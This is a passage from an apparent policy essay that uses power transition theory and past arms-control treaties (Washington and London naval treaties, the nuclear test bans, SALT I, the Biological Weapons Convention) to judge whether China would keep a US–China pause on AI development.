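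Kim used a different statistic, a rank correlation called tau-b, which has its own problems. No formula can correct for the fact that states sign alliances for many reasons. Greve and Levy observe that two states with strong common interests may not need a treaty, so a low score does not show that either is dissatisfied. The measure suits China particularly badly because China's only formal defence pact is with North Korea, so its score against the United States depends mostly on how many allies the United States has.

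Dory (2020), in *Satisfaction and State (Mis)behavior*, objects that researchers mean to measure a state's view of the international system but instead measure its relations with another state. This makes it hard to explain why allies fight, as Austria and Prussia did in 1866. The E-International Relations essay raises a related problem: any measure based on closeness to the dominant power rates that power as perfectly satisfied, so it could never detect an American government's dissatisfaction with its own order.

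### Why a build-up may only show rivalry

Military spending has an advantage as a measure of satisfaction because it costs governments real money. But it also rises with economic growth. Suppose a satisfied rising state spends 2 per cent of its output on its armed forces every year. If its economy grows by 8 per cent a year, its military spending will more than double in a decade. If the dominant power also spends a constant share and its economy grows by 3 per cent a year, its military spending will rise by about a third. The rising state seems to be arming much faster, though neither government has changed its policy. A researcher who took this as a sign of dissatisfaction would be counting economic growth twice, as evidence of both power and dissatisfaction.

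Lemke and Werner looked only for unusual build-ups, which helps with this but not with rivalry. Greve and Levy point out that a state will often arm in response to an adversary's arming, even if it is happy with the status quo. Each side's build-up may then make the other look dissatisfied. Organski and Kugler wrote that satisfied powers do not fight, but Greve and Levy list Britain in 1914 and 1939 and the United States in 1917 and 1941 as satisfied powers that did.

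Governments also arm because they expect a war, so a build-up in the two or three years before one may simply reflect that expectation. Similarly, a sudden rush to build data centres in China would be poor evidence of anger at the American-led order, because it might only mean that Beijing expected Washington to race.

Votes at the United Nations come closer to measuring a state's opinion of the international order, since resolutions cover matters such as trade, disarmament and human rights. But most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so governments can vote to please an ally or an audience at home. The agenda also changes from year to year, and two countries may seem to drift apart only because a subject on which they always disagreed came up more often. The United States often votes in a small minority, which would make most of the world look dissatisfied. The voting record also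 begins only in 1946, after nearly all the classic wars between rising and dominant powers.

Some researchers have measured a state's satisfaction by its cost of borrowing, on the theory that a state which can't borrow cheaply is getting little from the system. Greve and Levy reply that borrowing also becomes expensive when people expect a war, which can happen between satisfied states. Some governments also avoid foreign loans on principle. Matsukata Masayoshi, who reformed Japan's finances in the late nineteenth century, called them "submitting to foreign control".

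Dory proposes measuring satisfaction by how states behave towards international organisations, and finds that this measure helps predict which states start conflicts. Of these measures, it would be the easiest to adapt to a pause, because some organisation would have to run the pause and China's conduct there would be visible. It is much less useful for 1914, when there were few such organisations.

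### Japan in 1894 and Germany in the 1920s

Greve and Levy think researchers should supplement statistics with close studies of single cases, where they can see what leaders said they wanted. They studied the war of 1894–95 between Japan and China. Japan feared China's control over Korea, disliked its place in an East Asian hierarchy led by China, and hoped the Western powers would recognise it as a great power. It had these grievances during several earlier crises that did not lead to war. Japanese leaders decided to fight only after Japan had reached parity with China, as power transition theory predicts.

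In this case, dissatisfaction was the motive and power determined the timing. But Greve and Levy also found that Japan's growing strength changed what its leaders believed, which makes the two causes harder to separate. If growing power causes dissatisfaction, some of the effect that a statistical test attributes to dissatisfaction is due to the shift in power.

Germany between the world wars is a harder case for the theory. Power transition theorists regard the wars of 1870, 1914 and 1939 as their best evidence, because each time Prussia or Germany was rising and dissatisfied. But Germany also reached parity with the dominant power twice in the 1920s, under the Weimar Republic, and kept the peace. The usual explanation is that Weimar Germany was satisfied.

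Rauch (2016), in *Adjusting Power Transition Theory*, examined that explanation and found that Germany was not clearly satisfied at any stage, though its discontent rose and fell. The historian Wolfgang Elz, in *Foreign policy*, describes German policy from 1919 to 1933 as "constantly directed towards the revision" of the Treaty of Versailles. Military spending would be a misleading measure of Germany's satisfaction, because the treaty restricted its armed forces and a researcher might mistake modest spending for contentment. Hantke and Spoerer (2010), in *The imposed gift of Versailles*, study what that restriction did for the German budget.

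Rauch suggests repairing the theory by treating satisfaction as a matter of degree and by comparing a rising state's power with the combined power of all the defenders of the status quo. Weimar Germany was always weaker than its opponents combined, so it had good reason to keep the peace whether or not it was satisfied.

The second repair makes satisfaction less important, since power alone would then explain peace in the 1920s. But power alone can't explain 1914, when Germany went to war even though it and Austria-Hungary had fewer resources than Britain, France and Russia together. Something else must have differed between the two periods, perhaps how dissatisfied Germany was or what its leaders thought their opponents would do.

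### Whether the dominant state seems ready to fight

In a recent extension of power transition theory, parity and dissatisfaction are necessary for a serious challenge but not sufficient. It also matters whether the rising state has turned its wealth into advanced weapons, and whether its leaders think the dominant state has the resolve to defend its interests. A rising state that lacks advanced weapons and believes its rival is resolute will back down. If it has advanced weapons or believes its rival lacks resolve, but not both, it will stand firm without attacking. If both are true, it is likely to escalate.

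Two cases illustrate the argument. When Columbus returned in 1493, the king of Portugal claimed the new lands, threatened Spain with war and prepared a fleet. Spain's rulers had spent their money on a war of succession and the conquest of Granada, and they believed the threat. They negotiated, and in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas they accepted a dividing line further west than the pope's, which suited Portugal. Germany had built the world's second largest navy before 1914 and, on this account, escalated because it had come to doubt that Britain would fight.

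China is the intermediate case. Chinese elites had resented America's military presence in East Asia since the 1990s, but relations worsened sharply only after about 2010. By then the financial crisis and the long wars in the Middle East had persuaded many of them that the United States was in decline. China pressed its territorial claims harder, but it still lacked the most advanced aircraft and did not attack anyone.

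All three rising states were dissatisfied, so these cases cannot show whether a satisfied one would have behaved differently. They do show that dissatisfaction is a poor predictor of when relations will deteriorate, since China's grievances predated the deterioration by at least a decade. The German case is the least convincing because some of the evidence for what Germans thought of British resolve is what British officials feared Germans were thinking. The three cases were also picked for their different outcomes, so they illustrate the theory but are a weak test of it.

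In a pause, perceived resolve would be Beijing's estimate of how Washington would react to a breakout. It is part of k in the pause inequality, which is what a country loses by leaving. A pause could therefore collapse without any change in China's satisfaction, because a distracted or divided American government no longer seemed likely to respond. Tordesillas is the closest of the three cases to a pause, since it was an agreement between a rising and a dominant power, and it shaped their claims well into the eighteenth century. Spain signed partly out of fear, but it also got most of the Americas, so the treaty may have lasted because Spain was content with it.

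### From wars to pauses

A dataset of wars would count Weimar Germany as a case of peace, because it attacked nobody. But its army secretly trained with tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union, which the Versailles treaty forbade, and a study of arms limits would count that as a breakout. Satisfaction could therefore be a weak predictor of war and a strong predictor of cheating, or the reverse, and none of the tests above would show which.

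A pause would also hide the behaviour that researchers use to measure dissatisfaction. If China stopped training larger models because an agreement banned them, its restraint would not show that it was satisfied, just as Germany's low military spending in the 1920s did not. Observers would need some other sign of what Chinese leaders thought of the agreement, preferably one recorded before the pause began.

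The states that sign an agreement are not a random sample either. Two governments that negotiate a pause have presumably found terms both can accept, so they are probably less hostile or more frightened than the average pair of rivals. A rule drawn from all pairs of strong states might therefore exaggerate the danger for them. The pace also differs, because Organski's transitions took decades, while the margin of safety in a pause can disappear in months in Gan's model. Measuring satisfaction every ten or twenty years may be good enough for studying Organski's transitions, but it would miss changes that fast.

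*From war to integration*, by Efird and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether satisfaction predicts cooperation. It examines when states integrate as well as when they fight, and explains both by the two states' relative power and joint satisfaction. The pattern held over two centuries of cases. This gives the satisfaction view some support, and the emphasis on joint satisfaction fits the worry that the United States might be the dissatisfied party. But states that integrate usually trust each other already, while an AI pause would be an agreement between rivals who expected each other to cheat.

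No dataset covers pauses themselves. Building one would require many agreements in which a leading and a rising power both gave up a technology they wanted, and a separate measure of how satisfied each side was when it signed. Only a handful of arms treaties come close, too few for the kind of statistics that Lemke or Sample used.

Kim, Kim and Morrow, and Rauch all conclude that a rising state's strength has to be measured against that of the whole coalition it might face, and this is the finding that applies most easily to an AI pause. On International Monetary Fund figures for 2025, China's economy was about 30 per cent the size of the combined economies of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia at market exchange rates, and about half their size after adjustment for price levels. Both figures are far below the 80 per cent mark. If all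 those governments would punish a breakout together, China is much further from parity than a comparison with the United States alone suggests, and even a dissatisfied China would have reason to keep a pause. The coalition offers the pause no such protection if its other members would stay out of a quarrel between Washington and Beijing.

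## What happened to past arms limits between leading and rising powers

The closest evidence on how an AI pause might fare comes from a few closely studied arms treaties. In the past century, the leading powers asked Japan, the Soviet Union and China to limit weapons that the three were still building or hoping to build. The three sometimes agreed and sometimes refused, and their choices give some idea of whether a rising power's strength or its view of its own standing matters more.

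### Why Japan accepted a smaller navy

Japan's naval treaties are the closest match to an AI pause. For almost fifteen years they kept Japan from building battleships, the most powerful weapons of the day, and held it well behind the United States and Britain.

The United States, Britain and Japan all had expensive naval building programmes in 1921. Japan's naval budget had grown nearly fivefold since 1917, according to *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022), and an economic downturn made such spending hard to keep up. In February 1922, at a conference in Washington, the three signed a treaty with France and Italy to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States). The three main naval powers would start no battleships for ten years, apart from two British ships. The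 treaty capped the American and British battle fleets at 525,000 tons each and Japan's at 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

The Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American total instead of 60. Its planners assumed that a fleet had to be 1.5 times the size of the defending one to attack with confidence. The American fleet would be only 1.43 times the size of Japan's if Japan got 70 per cent, but 1.67 times the size if it got 60. Japan accepted the lower figure in exchange for a ban on new American and British fortifications in much of the western Pacific, so that an attacking fleet would have no strong base near Japan. Japan also gave up its alliance with Britain for what the U.S. Naval Institute describes as a "face-saving" pact among four powers.

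A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt on battleship building to the end of 1936. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the relevant article. The London treaty also limited smaller warships, which the powers had kept building.

| Type of ship | American limit (tons) | Japanese limit (tons) | Japan's share of the American limit |
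|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships (1922) | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Japan's share of the four smaller types combined was 69.75 per cent, almost exactly what its navy had asked for. The United States also promised to delay its last three heavy cruisers, which would keep Japan's actual share of that type near 70 per cent until the treaty had nearly expired.

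Materially, the treaties were a good bargain for Japan. Its economy was only about a fifth the size of America's in the early 1930s, so the treaties allowed it a much larger fleet, relative to America's, than it could have expected in an all-out race. However, Congress might never have paid for such a race, and many Japanese officers doubted that it would.

Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, thinks status mattered at least as much. Japan accepted its ratio less than three years after the Western powers had rejected its racial equality clause, and it kept to the treaty after the American ban on Japanese immigrants in 1924. Oh argues that civilian and military leaders agreed to give up some warships in return for Western recognition of Japan as a civilised great power, ranked above the rest of Asia. Japan also needed foreign loans to industrialise,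 which gave it a material reason for the same policy.

Mukherjee (2022), in *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period*, applies the theory that rising powers turn against institutions that are closed to them or run unfairly. Japan was one of the three main parties at the Washington Naval Conference, which may have made its lower limit easier to accept. So a rising power can accept an unequal limit for years, even after public insults, if it values its place among those who set the limit.

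### Why Japan left

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. It had hoped that all the signatories would give notice together, but none of the others agreed. Its ambassador, Hiroshi Saito, told the US government that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and replace the treaty with one that was "just, fair and adequate". Japan proposed the same upper limit for every navy, set as low as possible.

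The Japanese Foreign Office's statement explaining the decision, reported in the United Press Association's *Full Security*, called the inferior ratio "detrimental to our national prestige" and a source of "permanent and profound discontent". But its first argument was that better warships and aircraft had made the existing treaties inadequate for Japan's defence.

On 15 January 1936, Norman Davis, who led the American delegation to the next naval conference, answered that equal navies would not make countries equally secure, because some had longer coastlines and more distant possessions to defend. He argued that an equal fleet would give clear superiority to a country that geography already protected. Japan then walked out of the conference.

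Ward thinks that slights to Japan's standing discredited its moderate politicians, and some evidence from the time supports him. Oh reports that in November 1934 the Japanese ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, told Davis that Japanese hostility to the ratio really came from resentment of the 1924 Immigration Act. President Roosevelt called this "a smoke screen", with some reason, since Matsudaira had himself negotiated the main compromise of 1930.

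Japan accepted the ratio in 1922, did not leave soon after 1924, and then signed a second unequal treaty, which is hard for Ward to explain if humiliation was enough to make it reject the limits. Ward can answer that hardliners need time to win the argument, but then something else has to explain why they won in the 1930s. In the *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues, 2019), Kanti Bajpai also counted fewer than twenty primary sources across all the cases in Ward's book, which is thin evidence for a theory about what people felt.

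Domestic politics explains the timing better. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition to arms limits among officers, especially on the Naval General Staff. This opposition came into public view over the London treaty. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had forced that treaty through, and Hamaguchi later died of his wounds. The Depression then ruined many farmers and small businesses. According to Oh, it discredited the moderates' whole programme, including their naval policy, which had not contributed to the Depression.

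The army's seizure of Manchuria in September 1931 changed what Japan needed a navy for. A fleet at 60 per cent might be enough to defend the home islands, but Japan was now conquering part of China against American objections, and its leaders had to consider how to keep the United States out. The United States had neglected to build up to its treaty limits, so Japan's relative strength had been greater than the ratio implied. In 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to those limits, and a Japanese spokesman quoted in *Naval Policy* in January 1936 admitted that this building caused "uneasiness".

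Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, concludes that the navy had sound strategic reasons to reject further limits. In Fatton's view, the failure was that civilian leaders could not overrule the navy and put diplomacy first, a weakness that dated back to the nineteenth century. According to *Return to great power competition*, the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the Manchurian crisis, and began a campaign in 1933 to win it back. The public was angry about the ratio, partly because of this campaign. When the government approved the withdrawal, the United Press Association's *Denounced by Japan* reported that the news caused "great rejoicings".

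The evidence conflicts on whether Japan wanted equal rank or more ships. The spokesman said in January 1936 that Japan had no wish to build up to the British and American level. If he meant it, Japan wanted the right to equality and could do without the tonnage. But in late 1934 talks, British ministers had floated a compromise that would recognise Japan's equal status in principle while declared building programmes kept the fleets in roughly their existing proportions. A government that cared mainly about rank should have found this tempting, yet Japan kept insisting on the common upper limit. Its navy had meanwhile begun to design the *Yamato*, a battleship far above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons.

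Ward is probably right that the inferior ratio was humiliating and therefore very hard for any Japanese politician to defend. But Japan had tolerated the humiliation for more than a decade, and Manchuria and the navy's hold over the government explain why it stopped.

Power transition theory also has trouble explaining this case. Japan had a fifth of America's output and was far from parity in national power. Under the theory, a dissatisfied state in that position should complain but mostly comply. Japan left anyway, at considerable risk. The naval journalist Hector Bywater predicted in *The Withdrawal* that its departure would give the United States the world's greatest navy by 1942. A government can evidently leave an arms limit even when it is so weak that starting a world war would look hopeless, though Japan also did that five years later.

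Japan left the naval treaties openly, giving the full notice required, so the other powers had two years to prepare. Several of its cruisers were heavier than it had declared, but it kept its battleship programme within treaty limits until the end of 1936. That year it used a clause in the London treaty that let a country exceed its submarine limit, and the U.S. State Department acknowledged its right to do so. Battleships took several years to build, so no country could gain a decisive lead in the first months after the treaties lapsed. On Gan's figures, a breakout from an AI pause could succeed much sooner.

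### China refuses one test ban

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The three had carried out hundreds of tests by then, while China had carried out none. The Soviet Union had cancelled its help with a Chinese bomb in 1959.

Beijing rejected the treaty within a week and proposed a conference of all heads of government to abolish nuclear weapons (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*). When China exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, its government again called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" (Chinese Government, 1964). It argued that the three nuclear powers wanted to protect their monopoly and restrain all other countries.

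China's complaint was of the kind Organski's theory describes. China had no part in writing the treaty, the United States did not recognise its government, and Taiwan held its seat at the United Nations. China's leaders also saw the treaty's equal terms as a way to keep their country down, with some justification. The treaty allowed only underground tests, which was a serious obstacle for a country that had never tested but a minor inconvenience for those with years of test data.

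But the treaty would have held back China's young nuclear programme, which is enough to explain why China refused it. France, whose programme was also young, rejected the treaty too and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974. Yet France had a very different place in the international order from China's. It was an American ally with a permanent seat on the Security Council, though President de Gaulle was hardly content with its rank.

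The later record also suggests that China's policy did not depend only on its international standing. In June 1966, after testing three bombs, China still called an American offer linked to the treaty "a fraud," according to Press' *Limited Test Ban* (1966). In 1971 it took over the Chinese seat at the United Nations, with a veto on the Security Council. Despite its much higher standing, it continued atmospheric tests until 1980 and never signed the treaty.

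### China signs another

By 1996 China had changed its mind about test bans. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground. The Chinese Foreign Ministry notes that China took part in the negotiations throughout and was the second country to sign, after the United States. China had carried out 45 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States.

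Under the treaty, China would therefore stop nuclear testing after about 4 per cent as many tests as the United States had conducted. American engineers could use their test data to check and improve computer models of warheads, but Chinese engineers had much less data. On a simple view of power, a country so far behind should have refused to stop, as China had in 1963.

In *Social States*, Johnston uses the treaty to test whether states ever cooperate against their material interests. He describes three ways that membership of international institutions can change what a state does. Its diplomats may copy how others behave, they may be persuaded that others are right, or they may respond to praise and shame without changing their minds. He calls the third social influence and thinks it explains why China signed. China wanted other states, particularly developing ones, to regard it as a responsible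 major power. Most of them supported the treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved by 158 votes to 3, so staying out would have damaged that image.

China's statement suspending its nuclear tests, two months before it signed, partly supports Johnston. According to the summary in Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, China gave the demands of many non-nuclear countries as one reason for the decision, and also noted that it now had an effective nuclear force for self-defence.

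That second remark suggests the best rival explanation, which is that China signed because it had finished the tests it needed. It kept testing during the negotiations, and UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* records further Chinese and French tests after governments had extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. China held its last test just before it announced the suspension. It seems to have been collecting the data it needed before it had to stop testing.

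Chinese engineers probably thought they still had more to learn, though. American weapons laboratories had run more than twenty times as many tests, and in 1995 they were still asking to keep small ones. China had probably run enough tests to have a weapon it could rely on, but fewer than its engineers would have liked. If so, China could sign the test ban because it already had the capability it needed, and concern for its image helps explain why it gave up the further tests its engineers wanted.

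Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe China's signature as part of a wider pattern. During the 1990s China signed three major arms control treaties that it had attacked for years, and its community of arms control specialists grew in size and influence. This pattern would be hard to explain by the state of China's warhead designs, since one of the three treaties concerned chemical weapons.

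The comprehensive test ban applied the same rule to everyone, and China had helped to write it. Negotiators also addressed some of China's worries about inspections by requiring 30 votes in a council of 51 before inspectors could enter a country. Japan's naval treaties had specified its lower rank as a number. China's inferiority in 1996 was larger, but it was not written into the treaty. A state concerned with its standing may find a hidden inequality much easier to accept than a smaller one that is made public.

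The treaty has not been a full test of durability, since it has never come into force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* discusses an American allegation, made in February 2026, that China secretly tested in 2020. Very small explosions are hard to detect, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether China has kept a promise it made partly for the sake of its image.

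### The Soviet Union as an acknowledged equal

The clearest attempt to combine an arms limit with recognition of a rival's standing came in May 1972, when President Nixon visited Moscow. He and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known together as SALT I. One limited each country to two missile defence sites. The other, an interim agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

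The freeze allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, with about 1,618 on land compared with 1,054, and up to 950 on submarines compared with 710. But the agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States led in both and had more than twice as many strategic warheads. Each side could therefore tell its public that it was not behind.

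In 1964, when the United States had far more long-range missiles, President Johnson proposed a similar freeze and Moscow turned him down. It accepted a freeze in 1972, only after it had caught up. The Soviet Union was still as aggrieved about American leadership as it had been in 1964, so the change in capability is the more natural explanation. Its economy was still only a little over half the size of America's, even on the CIA's fairly generous estimates, so in the terms used for AI, it had reached technical parity but not parity in national power.

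Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a declaration, the *Basic Principles of Relations*. In it, the two governments recognised each other's security interests on the "principle of equality" and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with good relations. Soviet leaders valued the declaration highly because the dominant power had finally acknowledged in writing that they were its equals. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger considered it much less important than the missile limits.

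Détente, the relaxation of tension that these agreements were meant to secure, lasted only a few years. The two sides had agreed to equality but not on what it permitted. To Soviet leaders, it implied a right to intervene abroad as the United States did. When they supported allies in Angola and Ethiopia, many Americans thought they were seeking the unilateral advantage they had renounced. Moscow, in turn, objected when Washington largely shut it out of the peace negotiations after the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, and when Congress tied normal trade to the freedom of Soviet Jews to emigrate. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended what remained of détente.

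The United States, the dominant power, was also unhappy with the terms. Many in Congress disliked a freeze that let the Soviet Union keep more launchers, and Senator Henry Jackson won a resolution asking that future treaties not leave American forces inferior. The next agreement, SALT II, set equal totals. President Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved it.

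The limits nevertheless outlasted détente by many years. Both governments kept broadly to the interim agreement after it expired in 1977, and then to the main limits of the unratified SALT II. The United States exceeded those limits in November 1986. The treaty on missile defences lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. In both cases the dominant power left first. The limits probably lasted because neither side thought it could win an arms race and both could count missile silos from satellites.

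Satellites could not verify compliance with another treaty from 1972. In April that year the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The same leaders signed an agreement that they largely kept within weeks of signing this one, so their view of the international order can't explain why they broke it. They had just won the recognition they wanted, but they still cheated in laboratories that other countries couldn't see into.

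Data centres, like missile silos, are large and visible, but research on more efficient training methods can happen in an ordinary office. If the Soviet precedent applies, giving China recognition would do little to protect a ban on that research, so it would be hard to make a pause last mainly by satisfying China.

### China and nuclear limits today

In January 2026 China had about 620 nuclear warheads, still far fewer than the United States, with 5,042, or Russia, with 5,420, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates reported in Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026). But China's arsenal is growing, and American officials no longer want to limit their own forces without limiting China's.

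New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. It expired in February 2026. President Trump rejected a Russian proposal to extend it and asked for a new agreement that included China (Dominican Republic Post, *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?*, 2026).

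China refused. On 16 October its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that Chinese forces were on a completely different scale, and that it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks "at this stage" (孟, *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*, 2026). Any government in the middle of a large build-up would have reason to call such talks unfair. The words "at this stage" also suggest that the objection depends on the numbers, as does Trump's account of a Chinese offer. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit in November, he said that China had offered to stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). If he described the offer accurately, China would accept a freeze at about a fifth of the American total, but not at the current level of an eighth.

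Later that day Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin held the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no arms limits, but the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep nuclear cuts before it would negotiate.

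Someone who thinks status matters most might argue that China softened because it had hosted the summit as one of three equal powers. But the omission might also have been a host's courtesy, and a new dialogue requires few concessions. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without any tangible result. It proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate. China's reply would be informative because the summit would already have given it recognition, while a freeze would preserve the present gap in forces.

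The size of China's arsenal is a weaker explanation for the suspension of its arms control talks with the United States in 2024. Officials from the two countries had met in November 2023, and China refused a second round the following July, although the balance of nuclear forces had hardly changed in those eight months. China's foreign ministry said repeated American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024) adds that China remained willing to talk on the basis of "mutual respect" and wanted the United States to respect its core interests.

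Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists doubts that Taiwan was the only reason China suspended the talks. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024), he points to the spokesman's full explanation and to the disappointing results of earlier talks between the two countries' experts. If Beijing expected little from a second round, it could cancel to protest about Taiwan and lose almost nothing.

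China also has reasons besides standing to object to American weapons in Taiwan. It claims the island as its territory, and the weapons would make an invasion more difficult. So the episode shows that Beijing will let a dispute about something else interrupt arms control, but not whether respect or security mattered more. Leaving an AI pause would hurt China much more than cancelling a meeting, though, and nothing in its nuclear record shows whether it would accept that much harm to protest about Taiwan.

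### Strength, standing and what counts as enough

Countries that were behind and still building usually refused to stop. The Soviet Union refused in 1964, and China refused in 1963 and again in 2026. Japan in 1922 and China in 1996 are the exceptions. Both had reasons to value the group of countries they were joining. They also had some reason to think their forces were large enough, since Japan could expect to defend its home waters and China had a working nuclear bomb.

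This matters for AI because how far China trails the United States depends on what a pause would limit. China's models are close behind American ones, rather like the Soviet Union's position shortly before SALT I. It is much further behind in computing power, as it is in nuclear warheads. If capability determines whether a rising power accepts limits, Beijing should be fairly open to a ceiling on models and strongly opposed to a freeze on chips. If standing matters more, it might accept a large gap in chips, provided the treaty did not state the gap as a ratio.

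The idea of having enough is also harder to apply to AI. A few hundred warheads can deter an attack by several thousand, so a country can stop building while it is behind and still feel safe. Nobody knows whether an AI model six months behind offers comparable protection. If it doesn't, the two cases in which a weaker state accepted an unequal limit are less encouraging for an AI pause than they look.

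In the table, "capability" means the balance of strength explains the outcome without reference to what the weaker state thought of the international order.

| Case | Strength of the weaker side | Its standing, as it saw it | Outcome | What the case favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan accepts naval ratios, 1922 and 1930 | 60 to 70 per cent of the American fleet in most types | A recognised great power, in spite of racial insults | Kept the limits for over a decade | Satisfaction, helped by good material terms |
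| Japan leaves, 1934–36 | Similar fleet limits, about a fifth of America's output | The ratio marked it as inferior | Gave notice and left openly | Satisfaction in part; Manchuria and domestic politics explain the timing |
| China rejects the test ban, 1963 | No tests | An outsider facing a monopoly | Refused and built the bomb | Capability, since France did the same |
| China signs the comprehensive ban, 1996 | 45 tests to America's 1,030 | A major power with an image to protect | Signed; the US alleges a secret test in 2020 | Satisfaction, once it had a working force |
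| Soviet Union and SALT I, 1972 | Rough nuclear parity, about half of America's output | Recognised in writing as an equal | Limits outlasted détente | Capability |
| Soviet Union and germ weapons, 1972 | Able to build them in secret | The same as for SALT I | Signed and cheated | Neither; the treaty had no inspections |
| China refuses three-way nuclear limits, 2026 | About an eighth of the American arsenal | Says the demand is unfair | No limits so far | Capability |
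| China suspends talks, 2024 | Almost unchanged since the previous meeting | Says the US disregards its core interests | Cancelled the second round | Neither clearly; Taiwan involves both respect and security |

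## How China judges its position and reads proposals to slow AI

China's record on nuclear weapons does not settle whether Beijing refuses limits because it is behind or because it resents the countries that write them. There is more evidence on AI. During 2026, Chinese officials, state media, scholars and engineers responded at length to American ideas for controlling or slowing the technology, and some of their complaints fit Organski's description of a latecomer. But several of them spoke just before a negotiation, when a government has good reason to sound more aggrieved than it is.

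### Which rules China objects to

Whether China is satisfied depends partly on which rules are in question. Johnston, whose *Social States* explained China's signature on the test ban, argued in a 2019 article, *China in a World of Orders*, that there is no single international order for China to accept or reject. He identified eight orders and found that China's support was strong for the rules on sovereignty, fairly strong for those on trade and finance, and weak for norms that promote liberal democracy or the free flow of information. A single score for China's satisfaction would average these differences, so it would be a poor guide to China's attitude to rules on AI.

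Xi Jinping's Global Governance Initiative, launched in September 2025, suggests that China is relatively content with the international order. In the initiative's concept paper, China complains that developing countries have too little weight in international institutions and that the United Nations has lost authority, but it disclaims any wish to overturn the existing system, as one would expect from a government with a veto on the Security Council. China took an angrier tone in its white paper on arms control that November, accusing an unnamed country of seeking absolute strategic superiority and objecting to export controls that hold back other countries' technology in the name of security.

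China's security officials share the second complaint. In an April 2026 editorial summarised by the research firm Trivium China (2026), Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named six kinds of threat to China. His list included "hegemonic coercion" and the great powers' technology contest alongside terrorism and espionage. A security minister is bound to dwell on threats, so the list is better evidence of what worries China's leaders than of how dissatisfied they are.

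China seems fairly satisfied with the United Nations but deeply dissatisfied with American control over advanced technology. That dissatisfaction hurts the prospects for a pause, which would concern chips and models much more than the Security Council.

China has also begun to build institutions of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and it came into being in Shanghai in 2026. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, presents it as China's answer to appeals from the Global South, meaning the developing countries. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that give a few developed countries 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of venture investment in the industry, and wants to avoid a "new historical injustice". The figures sit oddly with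 China's own position. Chinese companies are only months behind the leaders, and Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 Chinese language models, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

In Chan's terms, founding an organisation is a way of revising an order through institutions. This need not be hostile, and Qing Yuan wants the new body to work alongside the United Nations. But it exposes a tension between two ways China can claim high standing, as the spokesman for countries that the AI leaders have left out or as one of the two leaders itself. A bilateral pause would confirm the second claim and damage the first, because China would be joining the United States in setting limits for everyone else.

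Chinese scholars disagree about which claim matters more. The AI Safety in China newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected what several of them wrote around the Beijing summit in May 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to Chen's ministry, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective framework. A pause run by the two countries as equals would suit the think tank's view far better than Cai's.

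### From Geneva to Beijing

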